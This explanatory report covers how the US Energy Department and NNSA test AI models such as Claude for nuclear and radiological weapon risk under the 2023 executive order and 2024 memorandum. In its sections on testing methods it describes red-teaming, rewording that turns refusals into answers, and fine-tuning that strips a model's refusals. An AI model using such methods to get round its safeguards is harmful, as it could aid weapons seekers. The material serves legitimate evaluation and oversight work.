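# How the US Energy Department and the NNSA test AI models for nuclear and radiological risk

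## Nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and the agency that tests for both

Two presidential directives, issued in 2023 and 2024, gave the US Department of Energy the job of testing whether advanced AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or a cruder device that scatters radioactive material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) does this testing. It is a semi-autonomous agency inside the department that maintains US nuclear weapons and works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. President Trump has since withdrawn both directives, one in January 2025 and the other in June 2026. Much of the testing is secret. The public knows that the NNSA tested the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic, roughly when it did so, and some of what the work produced, but not the questions, the answers or the scores.

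### Two kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atoms. In a few materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, each atom that splits can cause others to split, and a bomb is built to make this chain reaction grow out of control. US law calls plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel such an explosion, "special nuclear material."

A radiological weapon spreads material that is already radioactive, of the kind hospitals and factories use every day, without a nuclear chain reaction. It does harm mostly through contamination and fear. The technical term is radiological dispersal device, and the familiar version is the "dirty bomb", which spreads the material with an ordinary explosive. A nuclear bomb is millions of times more powerful. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian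 radioactive material, most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive would do more harm than the radioactivity.

*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study requested by Congress, judges terrorists more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear explosive, because the materials are easier to get and the device requires much less technical knowledge. It estimates that even a crude nuclear device in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. It reports no known case of a terrorist group acquiring either type of device in the previous fifteen years. People who test AI models therefore have to consider both the remote danger of a nuclear explosion and the likelier but far less deadly danger of a dirty bomb. A model that is no use for a nuclear attack might still be some use for a dirty bomb.

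Building a nuclear explosive takes material, knowledge and engineering, and someone can have one without the others. Material means enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Knowledge means understanding what has to happen inside the device and why. Engineering means making parts that behave as the theory requires. A thief with stolen uranium may have neither the knowledge nor the engineering skill, while a good physics student has some of the knowledge but usually no idea how to do the engineering.

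The committee considered getting the material the biggest obstacle for terrorists. States control almost all of it, and the National Academies concluded that a terrorist group could carry out a nuclear attack only with a state's complicity or through the failure of a state's controls. The committee considered expertise a lesser obstacle. There is plenty of open literature on improvised devices, though its accuracy is doubtful, and in 1977 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought a small group could possibly design a crude device if someone else provided the material. Engineering would still be a problem, and the committee expected the resulting weapon to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, and liable to go off by accident. The NNSA also has to worry about governments, and for one that can already make its own material, knowledge and engineering may well be what holds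 the project up.

A chatbot can supply knowledge and perhaps talk a user through engineering problems, but it cannot supply plutonium. People disagree about how much this limits the danger.

### The NNSA and its laboratories

Congress established the NNSA in 2000. Its listed missions include the nuclear stockpile, nonproliferation, emergency response and the reactors that drive US Navy ships. NNSA (2021) traced the agency's origins to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and counted more than 50,000 federal and contract employees at its laboratories, plants and sites.

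Three laboratories hold most of the weapons science. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers the other parts of the weapon, including those that keep it from going off when it should not. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so the laboratories use computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing weapons still work. The Department of Energy, in *Nuclear Security*, calls this stockpile stewardship. The laboratories therefore employ people whose daily work is to judge, without setting one off, whether a nuclear device would function, which is very nearly the skill a tester needs to assess what a chatbot writes about weapon design.

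Two NNSA offices deal with weapons outside the US arsenal. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation tries to stop materials, technology and expertise from spreading. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation (CTCP) works against adversaries who are trying to acquire or use a device, and it manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, the specialists who would find and disable one. NNSA's *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats* (2021) described this division of labour. Published about a year before the release of ChatGPT, it also listed AI among the emerging technologies that might shorten the time needed to develop a nuclear weapon.

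Testing chatbots fits CTCP's existing work. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, its Office of Nuclear Threat Science studies improvised nuclear devices, radiological dispersal devices, the weapons of proliferating states and stockpile weapons that are no longer under a state's control. NNSA (2022) credited the national laboratories with the expertise for this work. A January 2009 version of NNSA's *Office of Counterterrorism* already described federal agencies relying on the laboratories' knowledge of weapon design to identify "novel and unconventional nuclear threats". A plan written with a chatbot's help would be such a threat. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says CTCP uses red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, to study how AI affects nuclear threats.

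An AI company can hire virologists and computer-security researchers, many of whom work in the open, but it cannot as easily hire nuclear weapon designers. Those who lawfully do this work in the United States work for the government or its contractors, and much of what they know is secret under a special legal category called Restricted Data. A company's own staff might be unable to tell whether a fluent technical answer from their model was dangerous or nonsense. Even if they could tell, they could not lawfully discuss it with most of their colleagues. Anthropic said it went to the NNSA because weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate these risks alone. This argument seems right, although a company also has its own reasons to advertise a partnership with the government. The NNSA, in turn, needs the developer to provide the model.

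### Chat models and ways of testing them

A chat model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the continuations that its training has made probable. The developer trains the model by running a vast amount of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. After further training, the model can answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Many products now also let the model search the web, run programs and work through long tasks by itself.

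Nobody can inspect an AI model and list what it contains, so testers have to question it, and the answers are hard to interpret. The same question may get a different answer the second time, and a small change of wording can turn a refusal into a reply. Wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. A refusal is also weak evidence, since it shows how the model responded to one request but not what it could have written if someone had found a way around the refusal.

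A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Claude 3 Sonnet was one in 2024 but would not be now. Officials have sometimes used the phrase more narrowly. An executive order of June 2026 refers to "covered frontier models". A model's abilities in cyber operations determine whether it falls under that term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and its nuclear knowledge is not considered.

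Red-teaming is testing by people who play the adversary. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described it as experts testing systems by trying to break them. A red-teamer can follow up a half-answer, change the story, or come back the next day with another approach. This makes the method good at finding problems that nobody had thought to list. It also makes the results depend heavily on who does the testing, and two teams can form different impressions of the same model.

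In an automated evaluation, a program asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies against an answer key or with the help of another AI model. The test costs little to run, and the developer can repeat it on every new version and compare the scores. But it covers only what the question writers thought of, and someone has to know the right answers. For the most sensitive nuclear questions, that person needs a security clearance.

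Neither method by itself measures uplift, which is what a government ultimately cares about. Uplift is how much the model improves someone's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot gives little uplift when it repeats a fact that anyone can find in a library, even if the fact looks alarming.

A model can know a great deal about a task and still provide almost no uplift. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on a written exam for piano tuners. It can explain why two strings slightly out of tune produce a throbbing sound, and in what order a tuner works through the notes. To test whether it makes anyone better at tuning pianos, an experimenter might take forty people who have never tried, give half of them the model and the other half a library book and a search engine, and have a professional tuner judge the results a week later. Both groups might do equally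 badly because the hard part is training the ear and the wrist, or equally well because the book was enough. In either case, the model's uplift would be close to zero.

Whether a model helps matters only to someone who has a piano. Even a model with a mediocre examination score might help that learner a lot, because they can describe what went wrong with the third string and get a useful suggestion on the spot, which no book can give.

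Testers cannot run the same trial with nuclear weapons, so they have to infer uplift from what the model writes and from what experts believe about where a real project would get stuck. That judgement is hard for anyone outside the classified system to check.

### Clearances and classification levels

The US government sorts its secrets into three levels by how much their release could damage national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is a person's permission to see secrets at a given level, which an agency grants after a background investigation. The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, and Q is the higher. To see a given document, a person must have the right clearance and also need the document for their job. Restricted Data is a category separate from the three levels, so a document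 can be both Secret and Restricted Data, and handling it requires the right clearance for both. Computers and buildings need approval as well. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud computing system with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, which Amazon Web Services helped set up. In an AI test, the tester, the question, the answer and the machine running the model must therefore all be at a suitable level. Anthropic told Axios that it believed its work with the NNSA was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, which describes where the model ran but not how secret the questions were.

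### Main events, October 2023 to December 2026

- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which tells the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear threats.
- **April 2024.** The NNSA starts red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **24 October 2024.** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum). The next day the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announces that the NNSA will lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.
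- **14 November 2024.** Anthropic makes the NNSA's tests of Claude public.
- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revokes the 2023 order on his first day back in office.
- **21 August 2025.** Anthropic announces a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into concerning and benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company built it with the NNSA.
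- **Early March 2026.** The Energy Department is reviewing its contracts with Anthropic after Trump orders federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to frontier models, with cyber capabilities as the test.
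- **5 June 2026.** Trump rescinds the 2024 memorandum. The public text of the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives no agency the task of testing models for nuclear risk. It promises a classified annex within 90 days.
- **August 2026.** The White House finalises the voluntary framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
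- **28 October 2026.** The company Scale AI publishes a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with "CAISSI", as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells it. This is apparently a new name for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until 2025.

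## The 2023 executive order and the Energy Department's testing plan

Very little of the 2023 order concerned nuclear weapons. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. The instruction for the Energy Department to build tools for judging nuclear danger from AI models takes up five sentences in section 4.1(b).

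### What section 4.1(b) required

The executive order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop a plan for the department's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds". The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". It does not define an evaluation tool, which could be anything from a list of questions to a program that submits them to a model and scores the replies.

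The Secretary also had to carry the plan out, but only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed. Executive orders often include this limit because a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. Only the plan had a firm date, so the department could meet the deadline even if it then ran out of money to carry the plan out. The order also twice directs the Secretary to use existing solutions, which suggests that the White House wanted something working soon and did not expect to pay for much of it.

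The order required the tools to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", but did not specify how far ahead "near-term" meant. The requirement makes sense because a test written for today's models soon stops being useful. Once models answer every question correctly, a better model gets the same score as a worse one, so testers who want some warning need questions that current models still fail. Harder questions about nuclear weapons tend to involve classified information, so this clause probably did as much as the word "nuclear" to push the work towards people with security clearances.

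The order required the department to develop, "at a minimum", tools to judge whether a model could generate outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security "threats or hazards". It lists nuclear and nonproliferation threats separately but defines neither. The first probably concerns the weapon, and the second the spread of materials, technology and expertise to countries or groups that lack them. The list omits radiological threats, but because it was a minimum, the department could have added them. It could also have counted a dirty bomb as a nuclear hazard.

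The remaining sentences limited the work to guarding against these threats and required the Secretary to develop "model guardrails" that would reduce them. She was to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators "as appropriate". The paragraph did not require the department to test any particular model or publish its findings. It also did not set a score at which a model would count as dangerous, or specify what should happen to a model that reached one.

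### The dual-use definition and the reporting duty

Nuclear and radiological weapons also appeared in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a powerful general-purpose model that could do serious harm. To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon.

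This is close to a definition of uplift, although the order does not specify a baseline for comparison. The drafters were evidently thinking of amateurs, since the example fits a terrorist group better than a government, whose weapons programme would employ experts. But a model that helped those experts solve an engineering problem might still have met the definition, because the order introduced its examples with "such as".

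A model met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had added technical safeguards against misuse. A chatbot that refused every question about bombs could still qualify if it would have answered them well without the safeguards. This rule seems right because people often find ways around refusals. It matters even more for open-weight models, because users can alter them to remove the safeguards.

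Nobody knows whether a model meets a definition based on dangerous abilities until someone has tested the model. Section 4.2, which set out what developers had to report, therefore used a threshold based on training computation. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better criterion, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but there was no lower threshold for models trained on nuclear physics or engineering.

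Within 90 days, Commerce had to require developers of such models to report their training plans, their measures to protect the models' parameters from theft, and their red-teaming results. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The red-teaming tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

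Nuclear weapons were not among the four. The order gives no reason, though a separate section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also has "a particular focus on biological weapons". One plausible explanation is that nuclear weapons require material such as plutonium, which a person cannot grow as they could a pathogen. A company could meet the interim requirement without testing its model on nuclear questions. The requirement was to report tests, so a company that had run none on a subject had nothing to report.

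The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) records that developers had reported to Commerce on their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. The White House did not disclose what was in the reports or whether any dealt with nuclear risk. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

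### What the department did

On the day of the 270-day deadline, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment on AI* (2024) reports that the Energy Department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and evaluation tools and was using the testbeds to examine risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and it does not name or link to a plan, the only thing section 4.1(b) required by that date. Perhaps the department wrote a plan and kept it secret, which would be reasonable if the plan described gaps in the government's ability to spot dangerous answers. According to the October fact sheet, the department had already used its tools "to test models' risk to nuclear security".

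The testbeds exist, but most of what the department has published about them concerns computer hardware. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated systems at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to machines with hundreds of nodes. Researchers use them to try out new chips, including some modelled on the brain, and to see which designs suit the laboratories' scientific programs. Laboratory teams also use them to red-team AI models on subjects including weapons of mass destruction. Some of the systems can hold classified data. The department had been building testbeds for decades before Biden signed the order, so the phrase "developed and expanded" doesn't show how much was new.

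The NNSA's own leadership gave better evidence that the agency was already testing AI models for nuclear risk. In May 2024, two months before the plan was due, NNSA head Jill Hruby told a Senate subcommittee that the agency was "red teaming artificial intelligence models for proliferation risks" (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Jill Hruby*, 2024). She tied the wider effort to the order. The NNSA had started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April, without waiting for the plan's deadline. Her testimony made the testing public half a year before Anthropic disclosed it, but did not reveal whose model was involved.

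The department created the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, the coordinating office that another part of the order required. Helena Fu was its director by July 2024. The office's first budget request, in the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024), was for $5 million. The published studies on the White House's anniversary list include a department assessment of AI's risks to the power grid and a laboratory report on AI's uses in energy over the coming decade, but no study of what information about nuclear weapons AI models contain.

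The amount requested for nuclear testing is less clear. The same budget request, from March 2024, sought more money for red-teaming "a wide range of open-source and industry" AI systems, so the NNSA meant to test both models that anyone could download and those that companies kept private. Hruby put the figure at $15 million, to build the ability to repeatedly assess how AI models might present nuclear risks. She gave that figure under both counterterrorism and research and development in her testimony, in nearly the same words. The total could therefore be $15 million or $30 million. Either way, it was around one percent or less of the $2.46 billion she requested for nonproliferation. By comparison, she requested $50 million to expand the use of AI in looking after the US stockpile.

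The $15 million request was also for the fiscal year that began in October 2024, after the deadline had passed, so the NNSA had to use existing funds for any work it did by July. Congress then gave the whole nonproliferation account $2.396 billion for 2025, about $69 million less than requested, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025). That total does not show whether the AI testing received the $15 million. The department sent this document to Congress after Trump had revoked the order. It still lists as a priority keeping experts who can evaluate the "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of frontier models at the right classification level, but it gives no dollar figure for that work.

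Government auditors have not publicly checked whether the Energy Department met its deadline either. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with how the department's intelligence staff use AI. A later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, covered only requirements that were still in force and applied across the government. It left out Section 4.1(b), which applied to one department and was no longer in force. The only source for the claim that the department met its deadline is therefore the administration that set it. There is no particular reason to think the claim false, but outsiders can confirm only that the testbeds and the new office exist and that some red-teaming took place.

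The public record is weakest on the guardrails. Neither White House fact sheet mentions the Energy Department developing any. The classifier that Anthropic announced with the NNSA in August 2025 fits the description, but the order had been revoked seven months earlier.

### Who would lead, and how to get hold of a model

The order gave three departments a role in testing AI models for nuclear risk. Energy had to build the testing tools. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate, in consultation with Energy's experts, how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By the same deadline, it had to recommend to the president how the government should oversee models that might be misused this way. Commerce wrote the testing guidance and collected the companies' reports. Section 4.1(b) addresses the Secretary of Energy and does not mention the NNSA,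 even though the weapon designers work at the NNSA's laboratories.

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), signed that July and August, divided much of the responsibility for testing AI models between Energy and Commerce. Energy took the lead on evaluating models for nuclear and radiological threats, in both classified and unclassified tests, before and after release. Commerce took the lead on unclassified testing for most other dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber threats. Energy would also run tests for chemical and biological threats, some of them classified, and would brief Commerce staff on classified findings if they had the clearances and needed to know. The agreement treated the NNSA as part of the Energy Department, so it did not specify which part of the department was in charge.

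The agreement created no binding obligations and committed no money, and either side could leave with thirty days' notice. But it had a five-year term, and the Energy Department signed it under the department's own founding statute, so it did not depend on the 2023 order for its legal authority.

The Energy and Commerce departments had intended to announce their memorandum of understanding within thirty days of signing. They announced it on 30 October 2024, more than two months after the last signature and six days after the 2024 national security memorandum gave the NNSA the lead on nuclear risks. The Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), highlighted classified work on chemical and biological risks but did not mention Energy's lead on nuclear risks.

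Access to the models was the harder problem. A developer's model is its most valuable property, and the order treated theft of the parameters as a danger that warranted reporting. Testers can use secret questions only if the model is moved onto a classified system. Otherwise, they are limited to questions that reveal nothing secret. The order did not specify which approach to use. Its definition of a testbed also called for "transparent" testing, which is hard to reconcile with questions and answers that most people are not allowed to see.

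The agreement with Commerce provided some of the missing arrangements. Commerce would lead negotiations with AI companies for access on behalf of both departments, and Energy would offer classified cloud systems on which approved staff could run tests. The two departments' lawyers would negotiate any further agreements needed when a company's confidential information was involved. The NNSA first got access to Claude before the agreement was signed, because Anthropic approached it voluntarily. That testing began in April 2024. Without Anthropic's cooperation, the order would have entitled the government to reports about the company's largest models, but section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy no power to demand the models themselves.

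## The 2024 memorandum that put the NNSA in charge

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) put the NNSA in charge of testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, and set out what it had to build and by when. The memorandum didn't give the NNSA power to demand a model from a developer either, and relied on voluntary testing. It was addressed to 26 senior officials, and most of the text concerns other matters, such as visas for engineers, electricity for data centres and the government's own use of AI. A classified annex covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including adversaries' use of AI, and may contain further instructions on testing AI models for nuclear risk.

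### Which agency tests for what

Section 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Commerce Department the government's main point of contact with AI developers. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release, for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. Nuclear risk is the only one excluded from AISI's testing, in a parenthesis at the end of the list that gives the Energy Department the lead on it.

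The exclusion covers even unclassified tests, which secrecy alone would not seem to require. A plausible reason is that the answer to a harmless-looking question can reveal a secret, and only someone who knows the secret can tell. The parenthesis mentions nuclear but not radiological risk, so on a literal reading AISI could have led unclassified tests about dirty bombs. The omission was probably imprecise drafting, since section 3.3(f) assigns both subjects to the Energy Department.

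*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a senior official calling the memorandum "a formal charter" for AISI. It lists the main safety tasks, including the cyber testing, but omits the nuclear testing. The task mattered more inside the NNSA. Wendin Smith, who ran the agency's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office, told Axios in November 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" in testing what AI models could produce on nuclear and radiological subjects.

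Any agency that tested a model had to send AISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the developer. This looks awkward for nuclear findings, because the NNSA would have to pass a classified result to a Commerce official with the right clearance, who would then have to find someone at the company who was also cleared. The NNSA was already red-teaming Claude in a secure environment and dealing directly with Anthropic. That direct contact could continue, because the memorandum made AISI the "primary" contact rather than the only one.

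### What the NNSA had to build

Section 3.3(f)(iii) gave the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days (until 21 February 2025) to "seek to develop" a capability for "rapid systematic testing". The tests had to show whether AI models could "generate or exacerbate" nuclear and radiological risks. A model would exacerbate a risk if it helped a group that was already trying to build a weapon. To judge that, a tester has to ask what the group could have done without the model. This comparison is the idea behind uplift, which the memorandum does not require anyone to measure.

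Testing has to be fast because developers replace their models every few months, and by the end of a year-long test, hardly anyone may still use the model. It also has to be systematic, with each model asked the same questions under similar conditions, to show whether the danger is growing.

The department first needed computers that could run both unclassified and classified tests, using Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Restricted Data on weapon design helps testers judge whether a model's answer is correct. Threat information, meaning intelligence about what adversaries know and want, helps them judge whether a correct answer would be useful to an adversary. Without it, a tester might be needlessly alarmed when a model correctly explains something that a hostile government worked out decades ago.

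The NNSA then had to write automated evaluations and update them regularly. Weapon designers are scarce, and automating the routine questions and their scoring leaves them more time for the hard ones. The NNSA also needed an interface for red-teaming by people. A model on a classified machine has no connection to its developer's website or app, so the agency has to provide its own way to prompt the model and record the conversation.

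Finally, the department had to establish the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models onto these machines quickly and securely. Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain because anyone can download them, and they deserve early attention because nobody can recall them after release. The government's own models raise no commercial problem, although some may contain secrets. For a proprietary model, the department needs the developer's consent, and the developer will want to know who can copy the parameters, who can see the results and what happens to the model after the test.

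"Seek to develop" requires an effort but not quite a result. Like the 2023 order, the whole memorandum was also subject to available funds, and it provided no money for the long list of things the NNSA was to build in four months.

### Thirty days to test a model

The next deadline was firmer. By 22 April 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, the department had to use its new capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it. The 30 days began only when the NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so months spent negotiating with the developer or getting the model running on a secret system would not have counted toward them.

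One model was enough to meet the requirement. The memorandum defines a frontier model by public benchmarks and similar assessments, not by the threshold of training computation that the 2023 order used for its reporting requirement.

The evaluations had to cover the model's nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications". Biden did not define these terms. Knowledge presumably means the facts a model can supply, and capabilities what it can do with them, such as solving an unfamiliar engineering problem. Implications, which call for the most judgement, may refer to what the findings mean for an actual threat.

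The department also had to test models "without significant modifications" and, "as appropriate", after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to remove those refusals, with far less data and computing power than the original training took.

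Suppose testers ask a model a hundred nuclear questions, using the version its developer supplies, and it answers five correctly and refuses the rest. They then fine-tune it to stop refusing, and it answers sixty correctly. The first result is roughly what an ordinary user would get, while the second is a better guide to what someone could get by stealing the model's parameters, or by downloading them if the developer published them. If the fine-tuned model had answered only six correctly, the refusals would hardly have mattered, because the model could answer few of the questions even without them.

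Fine-tuning can add ability as well as remove refusals. A government with its own nuclear scientists could train a model on their reports and make it more useful to them than any commercial product. Testers who examined only the original model would underestimate that danger. "Other modifications" might include giving the model a search engine or letting it write and run programs, as many commercial products already do.

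A poor score from a fine-tuned model does not prove that the model is safe. The testers may have fine-tuned it badly, and a determined adversary would have more than 30 days to do it well. A company may also be unwilling to let the government retrain its model. The words "as appropriate" let the department skip fine-tuning, and the memorandum did not explain when that would be reasonable.

### The annual assessment for the President

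The memorandum required the department to send the President its first assessment of the results by 21 July 2025, 270 days after Biden signed it, and another at least every year after that. The assessment had to summarise the findings of each nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous twelve months, recommend whether any problem needed correcting, and state whether the testing tools were adequate.

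The possible corrections included steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data, so the drafters evidently worried that a model might reveal nuclear secrets. The memorandum also told the Energy Department and other agencies to consider AI when deciding what to declassify, because AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted documents.

The requirement for a statement on the tools was sensible, because a report that a model poses no danger is worth little if the tests were poor, and the testers often know best where the tests are weak. But they also have a reason to judge their own work leniently. The memorandum did not provide for anyone outside the executive branch to check their verdict, and it did not require the department to publish any of the assessment.

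Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the administration's approach for lacking "transparency, independent oversight" and ways for individuals to hold agencies to account. Toomey was concerned with how security agencies use AI on people, but his first two complaints also apply to the nuclear testing. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the test questions and answers, but a weaker reason to withhold whether the assessment exists.

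The President would receive a recommendation, but the memorandum did not specify what should happen as a result. Like the 2023 order, it set no score at which a model would count as dangerous, and it gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Cyber, chemical and biological testing

The instruction on cyber threats was shorter than the nuclear one. It required the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to develop rapid classified testing of whether models could help with offensive cyber operations within the same 120 days. Its wording, "shall develop", was firmer than that of the nuclear instruction, which included "seek to" before the verb. But unlike the nuclear instruction, it did not set a date for evaluating an actual model, require tests of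 fine-tuned versions or call for a separate annual assessment of the findings.

For chemical and biological weapons, the provisions for classified testing were weaker still. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI had until 22 May 2025 to produce a roadmap for future classified evaluations. The Energy Department then had until 21 July to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities for such tests. Homeland Security shares the work on the roadmap and otherwise supplies threat information, technical support and help with interpreting results. The memorandum does not put it in charge, although Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, describe it as responsible for chemical and biological threats.

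The roadmap had to include safeguards to keep anyone from misconstruing the evaluations as "offensive capability development". International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a secret government project that asks an AI model how to make them could easily look like a violation. The NNSA maintains an acknowledged nuclear arsenal, so its interest in weapon design is unsurprising. This may be partly why Biden could give it a detailed order while the chemical and biological work was still being planned.

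The memorandum provided for more unclassified testing of chemical and biological risks than of nuclear risk. By 22 April 2025, AISI had to try to test at least two frontier models for chemical, biological and several other dangers before their release, if companies cooperated. By the same date, it had to publish guidance for developers on measuring whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The guidance did not have to cover nuclear weapons, so a company that wanted to test its own model for nuclear risk could not count on instructions from AISI.

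### The agreement with Commerce and the TRAINS taskforce

Much of this division of labour came from an agreement the Energy and Commerce departments had signed that summer, which already gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear and radiological evaluations. The signatories included the Energy Department's under secretary for science, the director of NIST and NNSA head Jill Hruby. Hruby signed on 16 August 2024, so the NNSA had accepted the work before the President assigned it.

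The agreement went further on chemical and biological threats than the memorandum did. It called for the Department of Energy to run classified evaluations of them, while the memorandum asked only for a roadmap and a pilot. That may explain why the department's 30 October announcement emphasized this work. The memorandum was stricter about sharing results. The two departments had promised to exchange red-teaming results "as appropriate", and Biden replaced that with the 30-day rule.

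The agreement also made two people responsible for carrying it out: Helena Fu, who ran the Energy Department's coordinating office for AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of AISI. They were to communicate regularly about red-teaming and national security and expected to meet at least once a year. The Energy Department also planned to adapt NIST's general AI risk management framework to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The adapted framework could have given developers some of the nuclear guidance that the memorandum did not require.

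On 20 November 2024 AISI announced a wider group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. The list of subjects began with radiological and nuclear security, before chemical, biological and cyber threats.

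A taskforce chaired by Commerce gave agencies a place to compare methods, while Energy kept the lead on nuclear risk. A good way of scoring answers about viruses, for example, might also work for answers about reactors. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024), though it is not one of the three that do most of the weapons science. One of its representatives, the research psychologist Jessica Baweja, expected the taskforce to let specialists evaluate models before their release. The group would probably have had more trouble working together on classified nuclear questions, which many of its members presumably lacked the clearances to read.

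By May 2026 the taskforce, under AISI's successor, CAISI, had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST added this to the original announcement but did not list any tests the taskforce had run.

### Whether the NNSA met the deadlines

All three nuclear deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Before the change of administration, Liang noted that the Republican platform promised to revoke the 2023 order, but thought parts of Biden's approach might survive. The memorandum remained in force until Trump rescinded it in June 2026, so the deadlines still applied. There seems to be no public statement that the NNSA met or missed any of them.

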